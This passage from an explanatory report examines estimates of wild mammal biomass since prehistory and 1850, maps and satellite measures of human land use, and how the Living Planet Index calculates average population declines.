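Santini's team also said the census understates its uncertainty. Greenspoon and colleagues had assumed that every published population figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. They called this cautious because the published margins of error they found for the species with the most total mass were all smaller. But the Red List's figure for one species they discussed, the Malagasy giant rat, fell by a factor of ten between 2019 and 2022, which would cut its estimated total mass from about 50 tonnes to 5. This change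 is too small to affect the census total, but it shows that a factor of two can be too narrow for a single species. Greenspoon's team has since cut its estimate for wild boar, the species with the second-largest total mass, from 30 million animals to 20 million.

Clark explains in *The most abundant mammals on Earth* (2023) why such figures are so rough. African savanna elephants are large and easy to see from the air, but the Red List's methods for counting them include, according to one of its reports, "identification of individual animals, aerial counts, dung counts, and guesses". Its assessors then extrapolate the results to whole reserves, and warn against treating the numbers as concrete estimates. White-tailed deer are harder to count because they blend into the landscape and avoid being out where and when observers are around. Camera traps show how active the deer are but not how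 many there are per square kilometre.

Greenspoon and colleagues argue that errors for single species partly cancel when they add up thousands of them. Clark doubts that all the errors cancel. The answer depends on whether the errors are independent. If 100 equally heavy species each have an independent error of 50%, the total will be off by only about 5%. But if surveyors miss half the animals of every species, the total will be off by half, however many species it includes. The census partly allows for such shared errors, because it calculates its intervals by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, as if every species were wrong in the same direction. The intervals would still be too narrow if most of the underlying counts shared a bias larger than a factor of two.

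The dispute matters much less for the comparison with people and livestock. If wild land mammals weighed 55 Mt, they would make up about 5% of the combined 1,075 Mt of wild land mammals, people and livestock. Adding the entire census total to allow for the species that Santini's team left out would count some animals twice, and would still raise the share to only 7%. Wild land mammals would weigh as much as people and livestock only if the census were too low by a factor of about 50.

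### Changes since 1850

The same group's 2025 study, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, extends the estimates back to 1850. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarises the result as a 70% fall in the mass of wild mammals, from about 200 Mt to 60 Mt. The separate figures for land and sea are rounded, and those for 1850 add up to slightly less than 200 Mt.

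| Group | 1850 | Today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild marine mammals | 130 Mt | 40 Mt | −69% |
| Wild land mammals | 50 Mt | 20 Mt | −60% |
| People and domesticated mammals | 200 Mt | 1,100 Mt | +450% |

Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) describes the same change as a fall in wild mammals' share of total mammal mass, from around half to 5%. Most of that fall comes from the growth in the total mass of people and livestock. If wild mammals still weighed 180 Mt, their share would be 14% today. The loss of wild animals accounts for the remaining drop to 5%.

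Pinnock reports in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* that the human population grew from about 1.2 billion to more than 8 billion, and that the average person became about 30% heavier. Together these changes raised the total mass of people from about 50 to 420 Mt. The total mass of cattle, which make up about two-thirds of the mass of livestock, is now four times what it was in 1850.

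People and their animals gained about 900 Mt while wild mammals lost about 120 Mt, so the gain drew on more than the resources wild mammals had used. Our World in Data attributes the difference to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and high-yielding crops, which let the same land produce far more food, and to land clearance, which lets farmers keep livestock at higher densities than wild herds.

The team had past population estimates for only 37 large land mammal species out of about 6,400, and assumed that the mass of all the others had stayed constant, so the whole fall from 50 to 20 Mt comes from those 37. Pinnock notes that this assumption may understate the decline, because many smaller species probably declined too. It could also miss increases among small mammals that do well on farmland, though these would have to be large to offset the loss of elephants and bison.

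African elephants account for about 60% of the recorded loss of wild mammal mass on land. In 1850 they weighed roughly 20 Mt, about as much as all wild land mammals do today, and they now weigh less than 2 Mt. At 2,800 kg each, the average that Smil uses, 20 Mt would be about 7 million elephants. The old figure of 27 million that Bergman and colleagues tried would come to 76 Mt at the same weight, more than the study's total for all wild land mammals in 1850. The decline is hardly in doubt, but a different estimate of elephant numbers could double the 1850 total.

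Unlike many large species, the white-tailed deer of North America has recovered to numbers similar to those before European colonisation. Its total mass of 2.7 Mt is now the largest of any wild land mammal species, but it is small compared with the decline in the total mass of elephants.

### Whaling and the recovery of whales

Marine mammals account for three-quarters of the mass that wild mammals have lost since 1850. Blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales once made up about 80% of the mass of marine mammals. Inventions such as the exploding harpoon allowed industrial whalers to hunt them on a large scale, and the worst losses came in the middle of the twentieth century. Before industrial whaling, there were more than ten times as many blue whales as there are now, according to a Red List assessment that Greenspoon and colleagues cite.

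The data for whales are better than those for land mammals because whaling companies kept records of their catch. Researchers can use a population model to find the starting population that would leave today's number of whales after births, natural deaths and recorded kills. The result depends on the breeding rate assumed in the model and on how complete the records are. If whalers did not report some kills, the true starting population was larger than the estimate.

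The mass of marine mammals has begun to rise since the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, but about 40 years on, the Weizmann Institute of Science describes the recovery as very partial. Their total mass is still only about 30% of what it was in 1850. The census lists about 100,000 humpbacks, 100,000 fin whales and 50,000 blue whales.

Extinction records reflect almost none of the decline in wild mammal mass. Only about 2% of marine mammal species have died out since the 1850s, according to Nautilus, while the total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%.

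Fish also declined. In *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues (2021) compared the ocean before 1850 with the present. They used population figures for whales and seals where available, and two computer models checked against catches for fish. They estimate that marine mammals and fish heavier than 10 grams have lost about 2 billion tonnes, or 60% of their mass. The percentage lost rises with body size and reaches almost 90% among the largest animals. The margins of error are wide, especially for fish in deep water.

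Hatton and colleagues also asked whether people have taken the place of the ocean predators they removed. Those animals would have used energy equivalent to as much as 14 billion tonnes of biomass a year, while fishing brings in only about 0.1 billion tonnes, roughly a hundredth as much. People replaced wild animals with livestock on land, but in the open ocean they mostly removed them without replacing them.

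### Prehistoric baselines

By 1850, prehistoric extinctions had removed most of the mass of wild land mammals. The highest estimates of the mass before these extinctions are several times the lowest.

The most widely used estimate of the past mass of wild mammals comes from Anthony Barnosky's *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (2008), which covers mammals over 44 kg. Pablo Manzano and colleagues, in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, read it as giving about 200 Mt. Our World in Data, citing the same paper, gives about 120 Mt for land mammals 100,000 years ago. The common statement that wild land mammals have lost 85% of their mass comes from another study from the Weizmann group, *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds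 people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) reports that figure and a fall of about 80% for marine mammals.

Manzano and colleagues think Barnosky's figure is much too low, partly because of a 2016 study by Smith and colleagues based on methane, a gas that plant-eating mammals release as they digest food. Bubbles in polar ice preserve ancient air, so researchers can measure its methane and relate the amount to the mass of large animals. Manzano and colleagues add up the study's data to get about 800 Mt, and trust this more than Barnosky's figure because it fits the measured methane. But wetlands and fires also produce methane, so a good fit does not establish how many animals there were.

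They also made their own estimate of about 700 Mt from the density of grazing animals. They divided the world's land into two parts and left out Greenland and Antarctica:

- 62.1 million square kilometres of grassland, savanna, open woodland and northern forest, at 10 tonnes of plant-eaters per square kilometre, giving 621 Mt
- 70.9 million square kilometres of drier land and rainforest, at 1 tonne per square kilometre, giving 71 Mt

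The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 10 tonnes. Manzano and colleagues support it with estimates of about 10 tonnes for the ice-age steppe of Siberia, 10.3 for American bison before 1800 and 11.6 for the Serengeti today. Their data for Spain in 1750 also give 10.7, but those animals were livestock. African reserves average about 7 tonnes on moderately and highly productive land, and Manzano and colleagues attribute this partly to farms and fences that block migration. A protected grassland in dry central Spain, where red deer are the main grazers, supports about 4. At 7 tonnes instead of 10, the world total would be about 510 Mt, and at 4 tonnes about 320 Mt. Even 320 Mt is well above Barnosky's figure, but it still assumes that animals filled all the available land.

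These estimates cover different groups of animals. Barnosky's includes only large mammals, Manzano and colleagues count plant-eaters, and the present figure of 20 Mt includes everything from elephants to shrews. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that species with an adult weight above 50 kg make up about half the mass of wild land mammals other than bats. Their mass, about 10 Mt, allows a comparison between more similar groups. The table shows the loss calculated with each figure.

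| Prehistoric mass | Loss if 20 Mt remain (all wild land mammals) | Loss if 10 Mt remain (species over 50 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 Mt (Barnosky, as Our World in Data reads it) | 83% | 92% |
| 200 Mt (Barnosky, as Manzano and colleagues read it) | 90% | 95% |
| 700 Mt (Manzano and colleagues) | 97% | 99% |
| 800 Mt (Smith and colleagues) | 98% | 99% |

The mass has fallen by 90% if it started at 200 Mt and by 97.5% if it started at 800 Mt. The genomic estimate of a 95% fall in the mass of large mammals lies within this range. These percentages are close together because none can exceed 100%, but the fraction of the mass left is four times as large with the lower starting figure, a tenth rather than a fortieth.

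Today's 630 Mt of livestock is about three times the former mass of wild land mammals if that mass was 200 Mt, but roughly equal to it if it was 700 Mt. Manzano and colleagues conclude that the two are roughly equal, and use this to argue that methane from livestock is not far above the natural level. They add that the animals are now in different places, with many more in Britain than the land would naturally support and far fewer in Siberia and Alaska. Under either estimate, wild land mammals have lost nearly all of their former mass.

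The mass of wild land mammals fell from an estimated 200 Mt in prehistory to 50 Mt in 1850 and 20 Mt today, so 150 Mt of the 180 Mt loss came before 1850. A higher estimate for prehistory would make that early share larger. At sea, the great majority of the known loss came after 1850, once people had ships and weapons that could kill large whales in great numbers.

### Biomass movement

Rosenberg and colleagues define biomass movement as the total mass of a species multiplied by the distance its members travel in a year. Wild land mammals, excluding bats, weigh about 20 Mt and travel about 4 km a day on average, so their biomass movement is roughly 30 billion tonne-kilometres a year. The figure for people is about 4,000 billion, about 40 times the total for all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods together.

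Cars and motorcycles account for about 65% of human movement, so the figure reflects transport more than displacement. But people on foot alone move about six times as much biomass as all those wild animals. The uncertainty is large, and the two would be about equal under the highest estimates for wild animals. The biomass movement of ocean animals has fallen by about 60% since 1850, mainly because of fishing and whaling. Large animals travel further, so their loss reduces movement more than it reduces mass. On land, mammals over 50 kg make up about half the mass but 80% of the movement.

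### Mammals among all animals

Poultry outweigh wild birds, just as livestock outweigh wild mammals, but the data for birds are poorer. Poultry weigh about 30 Mt. For wild birds, Our World in Data reports estimates from two methods, 5 Mt and 24 Mt, while Rosenberg and colleagues use about 3 Mt. On these estimates, poultry weigh between about 1.25 and 10 times as much as wild birds.

People and livestock dominate the mass of mammals, but not of animals as a whole. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo put the mass of all animals at about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in the sea, according to BioNumbers' *Total animal biomass on Earth (mainly marine)*. That is about 12 billion tonnes of live weight. Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life* reports that people account for 2.5% of animal mass, livestock for 4%, and wild mammals and birds together for 0.38%. Insects, spiders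 and other land arthropods weigh about as much as people and livestock combined, and *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* notes that the vast majority are still wild.

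## Maps and satellite records of converted land

Farms and towns take up land that wild animals once lived on. Published estimates of how much of the world's land people have taken over range from about a fifth to about four-fifths, mainly because researchers differ on what counts as taken over.

### Converted, used and modified land

People convert land when they replace a natural ecosystem with cropland, pasture, a plantation or buildings. They use land when they take something from it, so used land also includes natural savanna where cattle graze and natural forest where villagers cut firewood. Human modification is a score of human pressure on a place, from 0 for none to 1 for the most heavily built-up land. A forest that nobody uses can score above 0 if a town is nearby.

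An invented district of 100 km² shows how much the choice matters. The scores in the table roughly follow the scale in *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems* (Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2025).

| Land in the district | Area | Converted | Used | Modification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 2 km² | yes | yes | 0.85 |
| Fields with one crop a year | 18 km² | yes | yes | 0.39 |
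| Natural savanna with cattle | 30 km² | no | yes | 0.30 |
| Forest where villagers cut firewood | 20 km² | no | yes | 0.05 |
| Unused forest within reach of the town | 20 km² | no | no | 0.02 |
| Remote forest | 10 km² | no | no | 0 |

People have converted 20% of the district and use 70% of it. The modified share is 90% if scores of at least 0.01 count as modified, but 50% if the threshold is 0.1. The average score of 0.19 measures the intensity of modification, so it does not mean that 19% of the district has been lost. A district with only grazing land, and no fields or buildings, could have the same average.

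The global figures differ in the same way. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) estimates that in 2015 cropland covered 12.2% of the world's land outside Antarctica, intensively used pasture 6.0%, rangeland that had replaced other vegetation 2.4%, and built-up areas just under 0.5%. In total, about 21% had been converted, not counting timber plantations. Livestock grazed another 16.5% that still had its natural vegetation, bringing the share used for farming and building to about 37%.

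The used share is higher still if it includes forests where people cut wood. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts cropland, grazing land, forestry and built-up land at 84 of 132 million km², or 64%. This total depends partly on how the team classified land. They first mapped wilderness and the other uses, then classed most of the remaining open land as grazing land. This gave 47 million km² of grazing land, compared with 32 million km² of pasture in *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles from national figures. Some of the extra 15 million km² may have very few livestock on it.

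### Reconstructing past land use

Satellite records of land cover go back only a few decades, so researchers calculate earlier land use mostly from population. Klein Goldewijk's team maintains the most widely used reconstruction, the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which goes back to 10,000 BCE.

From 1960 onwards, HYDE follows FAO's national statistics. For earlier dates, it multiplies each country's estimated population by the estimated amount of land each person used. It projects land per person back from the 1960 value along a curve whose shape depends on the few historical sources available for that country. For example, a province with 200,000 people in 1700 had 1,000 km² of cropland if each person needed half a hectare of crops, but only 600 km² if each needed 0.3 hectares.

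The team then distributes this total over a map, filling the most suitable land first. Satellite images show where the fields are for recent dates, but the further back the map goes, the more the team relies on general rules about where people would have farmed. Because HYDE derives land use from population, it is not independent evidence that population growth caused farming to spread.

According to HYDE, cropland and grazing land together covered about 7% of the world's land in 1700, 14% in 1850 and 37% in 2015. The estimates for grazing land are less certain than those for cropland. Even if the 1850 figure were twice as high, farmland could hardly explain why the total mass of wild land mammals had already fallen by then to less than half its prehistoric level. Many of the largest species died out before farming began.

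### Land inhabited 12,000 years ago

In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) used HYDE to classify the world's land at 60 dates. They divided the land into about 1.4 million hexagons of 96 km² each. A hexagon is "wildland" if it has no people, crops, grazing or towns. An inhabited hexagon is "cultured" if crops, grazing and towns together cover less than 20% of it, and "intensive" if they cover more.

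On this classification, people already inhabited 72.5% of the land in 10,000 BCE, and the other 27.5% was wild. By 2017, wildland had shrunk only to 19%, while intensively used land had grown from almost nothing to 51%. Most of the change over those 12,000 years therefore came from heavier use of land that people already inhabited.

The 72.5% figure is uncertain because it depends on how widely the HYDE model spreads a very small population. HYDE puts the world population in 10,000 BCE at 4.4 million, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. That averages about three people per hexagon, and a hexagon counts as inhabited if it has even one person. An earlier version of HYDE spread people less widely and left 82% of the land as wildland as late as 6000 BCE. The newer version may still miss people, since it leaves nearly half of North America empty in 10,000 BCE, which conflicts with much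 of the archaeological evidence.

Ellis and colleagues argue that people can inhabit land for a long time without causing heavy losses. Many hunter-gatherers and early farmers burned small patches of vegetation, or cultivated a field for a few years and then let it regrow. These practices produced a patchwork of vegetation of different ages, which in many regions lasted for thousands of years and sometimes gave other species more habitat. The researchers blame present losses mainly on later societies that took over such landscapes and used them more intensively. They also found that in areas now considered natural, the present number of vertebrate species is more closely related to maps of past land use than to maps of current land use.

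That relationship is only a correlation, and both people and animals tend to be more numerous in warm, wet places. The period studied also begins after Australia had lost nearly all its large animals and the Americas many of theirs. Ellis and colleagues accept that some societies with low-intensity land use caused extinctions. Their argument is plausible for the smaller species that survived these early losses, but much weaker for the largest animals.

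### From satellite images to pressure scores

A satellite sensor measures how much light each small square of ground, or pixel, reflects at several wavelengths. Living leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red light, while bare soil reflects the two more evenly. Repeated images help distinguish crops from forest, because a wheat field turns from bare to green and back within a year, while an evergreen forest stays green. Researchers train a program on pixels whose land cover they know, and the program assigns every other pixel to the type it most resembles.

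The result is a map of land cover, which differs from land use. A savanna with cattle can look the same from space as one with antelope. Researchers therefore combine the images with national statistics, as HYDE and Matej's team do. If a country reports 50,000 km² of cropland, they first assign it to pixels that look like fields, then to mixed or open land until they reach the total. Both start from the same European Space Agency map, so their maps share its errors. Riggio, Baillie and colleagues (2020), in *Global human influence maps reveal clear opportunities*, put the European map's overall accuracy at 75% and note that such maps are less accurate where different types of cover lie close together.

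Pressure maps add information that satellites record poorly or not at all. Theobald and colleagues combine 16 kinds of pressure, including towns, crops, grazing, roads, power lines, mines, reservoirs and air pollution. For each one, they multiply the share of a cell that it covers (F) by an intensity between 0 and 1 (I):

H = F × I

They then combine the separate scores:

H(total) = 1 − (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × … × (1 − H₁₆)

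Suppose fields with one crop a year cover half of a cell and a minor road covers a tenth. The fields score 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195 and the road 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076. The total is 1 − 0.805 × 0.924, or about 0.26, slightly less than the two scores' sum of 0.27. This formula keeps the total from exceeding 1 and reduces double counting where several pressures occur together, as roads and houses usually do.

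Theobald and colleagues base the intensities on how much non-renewable energy it takes to maintain each activity on a given area, not on counts of animals. This leads to some odd results for wildlife. A planted pine forest has an intensity of only 0.06, so it falls in the "low modification" class even if it completely replaced a natural forest. Grazing land has an intensity of 0.30, even if the native grasses are still there.

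For 2022, Theobald and colleagues estimate that 43% of land had very low modification (a score below 0.01), 27% low (0.01 to 0.1), 20% moderate (0.1 to 0.4), 8% high and 2% very high. The average score was 0.11 overall, and biome averages ranged from less than 0.005 in the tundra to 0.28 in temperate broadleaf forests. Agriculture was the strongest pressure on 47% of the land. In a separate series that leaves out roads, mines and other pressures without historical data, the average score rose by about 17% between 1990 and 2020, and scores increased on 24% of the land.

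The team checked the map against people's assessments of detailed aerial and satellite images from 1,000 sites. The typical error was 0.18, more than the global average score. The sample deliberately included many built-up areas, where errors can be larger, but the map is still clearly more reliable for large regions than for a single place.

### How much land remains intact

Riggio and colleagues compared four maps of human pressure, using similar definitions of very low and low human influence for each. The table also includes Theobald and colleagues' newer map, which updates the Global Human Modification map and uses the same thresholds. The figures for low influence include land with very low influence.

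| Map | Year of data | Very low influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthromes (Ellis's classification) | 2015 | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| Human Footprint | 2009 | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Low Impact Areas | 2015 | 33.8% | 56.2% |
| Global Human Modification | 2016 | 19.8% | 47.8% |
| Theobald and colleagues' update | 2022 | 43% | 70% |

The share of land with very low human influence more than doubled between the two versions of the Global Human Modification map. Human pressure was still rising, so the increase must come mostly from changes in method. Theobald and colleagues revised the intensities, mapped grazing land differently and used smaller cells, so more cells contain no road or field. Comparing the two versions as a time series would therefore wrongly suggest that nature had recovered.

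The four older maps show fairly similar totals of intact land, but often in different places. Any two of them agree on only 52% to 57% of the land that either one classes as very low influence. Just 13% of the world's land is classed as very low influence by all four maps, and 21% by at least three. In tropical dry forests, two of the maps share less than 1% of their very low influence land.

Riggio and colleagues attribute these differences to errors in the underlying data and choices about what to include. The Human Footprint counts navigable rivers and coasts as routes people use to reach nearby land, so a roadless stretch of river in the Amazon can be classed as disturbed on that map but not on the others. Global Human Modification includes mines and power lines, while Low Impact Areas includes recent changes in forest cover.

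The maps agree best in cold and dry places, where most of the intact land lies. At least three of them class more than half of the tundra and of the northern conifer forests as having very low human influence, but less than 1% of temperate grasslands and tropical dry forests. People have mostly left intact the land that was hardest to farm. *Three global conditions for biodiversity conservation and sustainable use* classes 26.5% of land as large wild areas, which have 0.1% of the world's people and produce 0.3% of its food calories. The intact share of the land therefore overstates how much of the best habitat is left.

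### Farmland and forest today

According to the FAO, farmland covered 48 million km² in 2023, more than a third of the world's land, with 16 million km² of cropland and 32 million km² of permanent pasture. More than two-thirds of farmland is used for animal products, since farmers also grow feed on some of the cropland. Between 2001 and 2023, cropland grew by about 0.8 million km², mostly in Africa, while pasture shrank by 1.5 million km². The loss of pasture does not necessarily mean more room for wild animals, since farmers may have ploughed some of it.

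FAO also publishes the Global Forest Resources Assessment every five years, based on reports from almost every country. The 2025 edition puts the world's forests at 41.4 million km², or 32% of all land, according to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows*. People cleared about 109,000 km² of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, while forest expanded by about 68,000 km² a year elsewhere, for a net loss of about 41,000 km² a year. Clearance has slowed since the 1990s, when the annual loss was almost 70,000 km² higher, according to Carbon Brief's *UN report*.

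Net forest loss varies widely by region. South America had a net loss of 41,000 km² a year and Africa nearly 30,000, according to Down To Earth's *Fuelwood demand emerges as major driver of global forest loss*. Together they lost far more than the net world total, so forests elsewhere must have expanded by about 30,000 km² a year. FAO counts planted forests as forest, so new plantations can offset the loss of old forest in the statistics without replacing its animals. Only about 12 million km², or 29% of all forest, is primary forest, meaning native forest without clearly visible signs of human activity.

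Forest figures also leave out most of the land that people have converted. *Emissions Footprints of Agriculture Around the World 1970–2020* estimates that farmland replaced 6.8 million km² of natural vegetation between 1970 and 2020. Savanna, steppe, scrub and other open land made up 59% of that area, and tropical forests and woodlands made up 16%.

### Net and gross change

Net change in a type of land is the area gained minus the area lost, while gross change is the two added together. If loggers clear 100 km² of old forest in one part of a country and trees grow on 100 km² of abandoned fields in another, the gross change in forest is 200 km² and the net change is zero, even though the animals of the old forest have lost their habitat.

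Winkler, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Global land use changes are four times greater than previously estimated*, combined satellite maps with national statistics to track gross change from 1960 to 2019. They divided land into six types, such as forest, cropland and pasture, at a resolution of 1 km. About 17% of the world's land changed type at least once. All the changes, including repeated changes in the same place, add up to 43 million km², equal to 32% of the land. The 17% is the area that changed, although their summary says that change "affected" almost a third of the global land area.

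Many of the repeated changes involve little new habitat loss. Some occur on fields that farmers alternate between crops and grass, and others on abandoned farmland that people later cleared again. Land that changed only once makes up 38% of the total, and nearly half of that land became farmland, mostly in South America, Africa and Asia.

Winkler and colleagues found a net gain of 1.9 million km² of farmland since 1960. *Emissions Footprints* gives a much larger net gain of 6 million km² over a slightly shorter period, after subtracting 0.8 million km² of abandoned farmland. One likely reason for the difference is that land use statistics often count natural grassland as pasture if livestock graze there. When a farmer later replaces the native grasses, the converted area grows but the total area of farmland does not.

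### Plant growth that people take or prevent

Another way to measure land use is by how much plant growth it leaves for other species. Net primary production (NPP) is the amount of new plant material that grows in a year, usually given as its mass of carbon. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the part that people harvest or prevent from growing:

HANPP = HANPP(luc) + HANPP(harv) = NPP(pot) − NPP(eco)

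HANPP(luc) is the plant growth lost because people changed the land, for instance by building a car park on a meadow. HANPP(harv) is the growth that people harvest or their livestock eat, including losses during harvest. NPP(pot) is how much would grow without any land use, which researchers estimate with a vegetation model. *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change* defines NPP(eco) as the growth still available to organisms after conversion and harvest.

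Matej and colleagues estimate that without land use, plant growth in 2020 would have contained 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. People harvested 10.3 billion tonnes and reduced growth by a net 1.4 billion tonnes, so they appropriated 11.7 billion tonnes, or 19%. The share was 68% on cropland, 15% on grazing land and 11% in forests used for wood. By region, it ranged from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 36% in Europe, with Asia at 30%. Riggio and colleagues cite an older global estimate of a quarter.

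A lower HANPP does not always mean more wildlife. Suppose a field would naturally produce 10 tonnes of growth. As cropland it produces 8, of which the farmer harvests 6. HANPP is 2 + 6 = 8 tonnes, or 80%. With fertiliser and irrigation, the same field produces 12 tonnes and the farmer harvests 9. HANPP(luc) is now −2, so the total is 7 tonnes, or 70%. This leaves more growth for other species, but if the farmer also sprays pesticide, there may be fewer of them. The world's cropland as a whole also produces more than natural vegetation would in the same places, by about 10%.

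People leave other species about four-fifths of the land's potential plant growth, yet the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by at least four-fifths since prehistoric times. Mammals can't eat all of the remaining growth, because much of it is wood or goes to insects, fungi and bacteria. Even so, the comparison suggests that food shortage caused only part of the decline, along with hunting and the loss of access to the most productive land.

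### What maps miss

Maps of this kind cover only land. *Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains*, a 2026 review, describes human use of the ocean as a set of overlapping pressures rather than dense physical occupation. On the seabed, the closest parallel to ploughing is bottom trawling, in which boats drag heavy nets across the sea floor. Satellites cannot image the deep seabed, so researchers infer where trawling happens from ship movements, which show where a net probably passed but not what lived there before. People do convert some coastal habitats outright, for instance by turning mangroves into shrimp ponds.

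On land, the largest omission is hunting. Theobald and colleagues do not map it, partly because traditional hunting has often been compatible with wildlife, and Riggio and colleagues note that satellite images are likely to miss hunting, foraging and firewood gathering. The nearest substitute is a measure of how easily people can reach a place, based on the size of nearby towns and the travel time from them. It can add at most 0.09 to the overall score. A forest where hunters have killed every monkey and large bird therefore gets the same score as an equally accessible forest where nobody hunts. The hunted forest can also qualify as primary forest in FAO's statistics.

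Pressure maps also omit the loss of animals that disappeared long ago. The tundra has the lowest average modification score of any major habitat type, even though the mammoths that once grazed across much of the far north are extinct.

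## Repeated counts of animal populations since 1970

Researchers also count animals repeatedly in the same places, because maps of land use do not record the animals themselves. The Living Planet Index is based on the largest collection of such counts for vertebrates. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculates the index, and the conservation organisation WWF publishes it every two years. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline in monitored populations between 1970 and 2022 at 73%. Newspapers often misreport this average as the loss of 73% of the world's wildlife.

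### How the index works

A population in the index is a group of animals of one species that researchers have monitored in one location. In *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, ZSL's guide to its method, Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024) explain that some data series are head counts, while others give animals per square kilometre or the number of nests. Each series needs figures from at least two years. If two surveys overlap, such as one of British blackbirds and one of European blackbirds, ZSL normally uses only the larger or better one.

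For each population, ZSL calculates the change from one year to the next, where N is the size of the population and t is the year:

d = log₁₀(N_t / N_(t−1))

A fall from 200 animals to 180 gives −0.046, and a rise from 50 to 60 gives +0.079. On this scale, halving and doubling a population give values of equal size and opposite sign.

Most series have gaps. If a series has fewer than six counts, ZSL assumes the population changed at a constant yearly rate between them, so a population of 400 in 1990 and 100 in 2000 falls by about 13% a year. For longer series, it usually fits a smooth curve through the counts.

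ZSL then averages the changes in stages. If the two populations above belong to one species, their average is +0.017, a rise of 3.9%. If the only other species in the group fell by 10%, the average for the group is −0.015, a fall of 3.3%. The groups are birds, mammals, fish, and a single group for reptiles and amphibians. ZSL combines the groups within each realm, a large region with its own characteristic animals, and then combines the realms. At both stages it weights the averages by the number of known species. Land, fresh water and sea each count for a third of the final figure.

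*The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) introduced these weights. The Palearctic, the realm that includes Europe and northern Asia, has 10.6% of all land vertebrate species, and 43.3% of those are birds. Its land birds therefore count for 0.106 × 0.433 × ⅓, or about 1.5%, of the global index, no matter how many of them are monitored.

The last step links the yearly averages (d̄) into a chain that starts at 1 in 1970:

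I_t = I_(t−1) × 10^d̄

If the average population falls by 3.3% in the first year and 2% in the second, the index goes from 1 to 0.967 and then to 0.948. A total decline of 73% over 52 years is about 2.5% a year. A series of counts from 1995 to 2005 affects only the ten yearly changes in that period, but because each index value is calculated from the previous one, any error in the 1970s raises or lowers every later value.

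### The 2026 results

The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. According to Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, 50% of the populations fell, 43% rose and 7% were stable. ZSL calls a population stable if it changed by less than 5% over the whole monitoring period. The average is still so low because the falls were generally larger than the rises, and because many of the steepest falls were in groups with large weights, such as reptiles and amphibians in Latin America.

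The table compares the last two editions. The figures for 2026 come from 3BL Media's *Amid an average 73% decline in wildlife population sizes*, which carries WWF's press release, and Our World in Data's *How does the Living Planet Index vary by region?*

| | 2024 edition (1970–2020) | 95% interval, 2024 edition | 2026 edition (1970–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −73% | −78% to −67% | −73% |
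| Fresh water | −85% | −90% to −77% | −85% |
| Land | −69% | −79% to −55% | −69% |
| Sea | −56% | −66% to −43% | −59% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −95% | −97% to −90% | −95% |
| Africa | −76% | −89% to −49% | −80% |
| Asia and the Pacific | −60% | −76% to −36% | −49% |
| North America | −39% | −57% to −14% | −28% |
| Europe and Central Asia | −35% | −53% to −10% | −23% |

The small declines in Europe and North America partly reflect the late baseline, since people there had converted much of the land before 1970.

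WWF lists habitat loss and degradation as the threat researchers most often report for these populations, followed by overexploitation. The counts alone cannot confirm what caused a decline.

### Why editions do not form one line

The 2022 edition reported a decline of 69% between 1970 and 2018, and the next two reported 73%. Each edition recalculates the whole trend since 1970 from a different set of populations, so comparing these figures does not show that wildlife declined sharply between 2018 and 2020 and then stabilised.

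The regional figures show how misleading it would be to compare the two editions. The index for Asia and the Pacific ended at 0.40 in the 2024 edition and 0.51 in the 2026 edition. If these were successive points in one series, the average population there would have grown by 28% in two years. The same comparison for North America would give growth of 18%.

ZSL excluded non-native species for the first time in 2024. Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) attributes that edition's lower figure in large part to this change. The same edition included 45% more African populations than the previous one, many of them declining. The 2026 edition added another 14% to the African populations and 38% to the African species. Changes between two years are therefore best measured by comparing both values on the line from a single edition.

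### Average change and total change

Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 1, while another rises from 100 to 199. There are 200 animals before and after. But the index uses the geometric mean of the proportional changes, which are 0.01 and 1.99:

√(0.01 × 1.99) ≈ 0.14

The average has fallen by 86%, although the total has not changed at all.

The average can also understate a loss. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) gives the example of black rhinos. Between 1980 and 2017, their number fell from 3,795 to 160 in Tanzania and rose from 30 to 50 in Botswana. Together the two countries lost 95% of their rhinos, but the geometric mean fell by only 74%, because the tiny population in Botswana counted as much as the large one in Tanzania.

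A decline of 73% therefore does not mean that 73% of animals have been lost, or that 73% of species are declining or extinct.

*Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) defends the geometric mean, which some critics consider a mistake, but criticises much else about the index. It argues that populations grow and shrink by multiplication, so a doubling should cancel a halving. This helps in measuring displacement because a population that falls from 100 to 1 has nearly disappeared and would have to grow a hundredfold to recover. A total would hide that loss if another population grew enough to offset it.

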